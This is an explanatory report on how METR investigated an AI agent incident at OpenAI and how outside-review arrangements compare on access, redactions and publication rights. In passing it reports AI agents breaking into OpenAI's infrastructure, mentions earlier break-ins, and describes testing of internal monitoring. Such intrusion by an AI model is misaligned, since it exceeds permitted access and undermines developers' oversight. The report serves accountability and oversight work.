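The researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts showing what agents did and how they reasoned, along with more than 70,000 messages and files. They didn't have time to read them all, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable. They couldn't question the internal model that was mainly responsible, which OpenAI said was off limits to its own researchers too.

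The visit was planned to last two days. OpenAI invited the researchers back twice, and on the last visit it gave them a more complete set of transcripts because METR had pointed out gaps in the data. OpenAI didn't pay METR, but it provided roughly $400,000 of free access to its models for the analysis.

METR could publish the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. METR's private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public version. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some figures to protect its intellectual property.

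METR's report opens with a statement that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. If OpenAI had removed something important and the two couldn't agree on how to describe the gap, METR could have changed that statement. Readers would then have known that something important was missing, though not what it was. Most redacted system cards include no such warning, so their readers can't tell whether anything important was removed.

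The statement doesn't cover subjects that METR couldn't examine. OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI's own investigation and plans to fix the problem. METR listed these exclusions, so readers know what was left out. METR also had no chance to check OpenAI's report before publication, so its findings don't confirm OpenAI's account.

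METR had proposed a much broader kind of investigation in July. According to The Decoder, such an investigation would trace the causes of an incident to specific training runs and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR thought this could take weeks or months, though a narrower investigation could establish basic facts sooner.

METR also admitted that it had worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. This worry influenced its drafting and redactions, and METR changed the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. It stands by its conclusions. Readers can take the admission as a sign of honesty, but they can't tell how much stronger the report would otherwise have been.

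### How the arrangements compare

The table compares Anthropic's written terms for formal reviews with three arrangements that METR has worked under.

| | Formal review under Anthropic's policy | METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic's February reports | METR's four-company report | METR's Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the reviewer see? | The full report, with rare legal exceptions | The report and some private evidence | Internal models and non-public information | Transcripts and messages, mostly from one week |
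| Who chooses the reviewer? | Anthropic, with the trust's approval | Anthropic | METR ran the project; companies agreed to join | OpenAI |
| What can the developer cut from the review? | Confidential information | Sensitive information, or the whole review | Its own non-public information | Any non-public information except the scope and terms |
| Can the reviewer object publicly? | Yes | Yes, unless Anthropic vetoes the review | Yes, but a company can leave first | Yes, though OpenAI can remove the details |
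| Does it cover incidents? | As part of a wider risk assessment | As evidence about the model | As evidence about wider risks | Yes, one incident |

Anthropic's policy gives reviewers the strongest written rights, but it covers periodic risk reports, not investigations of particular incidents. The Hugging Face investigation examined a real incident, but the developer decided which dates to include. In all four arrangements, the reviewer gets access only if the developer agrees to it or has promised it in its own policy.

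The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, doesn't need fees from developers, but it does need their cooperation to test models before release. Its publication terms are less clear than METR's. Readers would need to know whether a developer sees the results first, what the developer can remove, and whether the institute can say publicly that it disagreed. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a result is missing because the institute never ran the test or because someone wanted it kept private. A government evaluator may also have national security reasons for secrecy that a non-profit doesn't.

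On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised in an essay to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who stayed for months could find events that never reached a report, such as the invented break-ins in February. But if the developer chose the evaluators, controlled what they published and could end their contracts, much of what they found might never reach the public.

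There is little evidence so far of what the promises have changed. According to METR's page, one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring, in work published on 22 October. But METR had published the results of a similar three-week visit to Anthropic in March, long before the promises, so the OpenAI visit doesn't show that either company has started a new arrangement. The page, whose latest entry is from 5 November, has no announcement of a permanent team at either company, though the companies may have chosen other evaluators.

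Illinois's audits have not begun either, because the law takes effect in January 2027. A legal duty has one clear advantage over the voluntary arrangements, because a developer can't quietly withdraw when an audit goes badly. The audits' independence will depend on who appoints and pays the auditor.

Compliance auditors may also check different things than METR's reviewers do. Anthropic's policy separates the two kinds of review, and its roughly annual outside compliance check covers whether the company followed its procedures but doesn't judge the results. An auditor doing that kind of check could confirm that a developer had marked and justified every redaction without examining whether the hidden text undermined the developer's conclusions.
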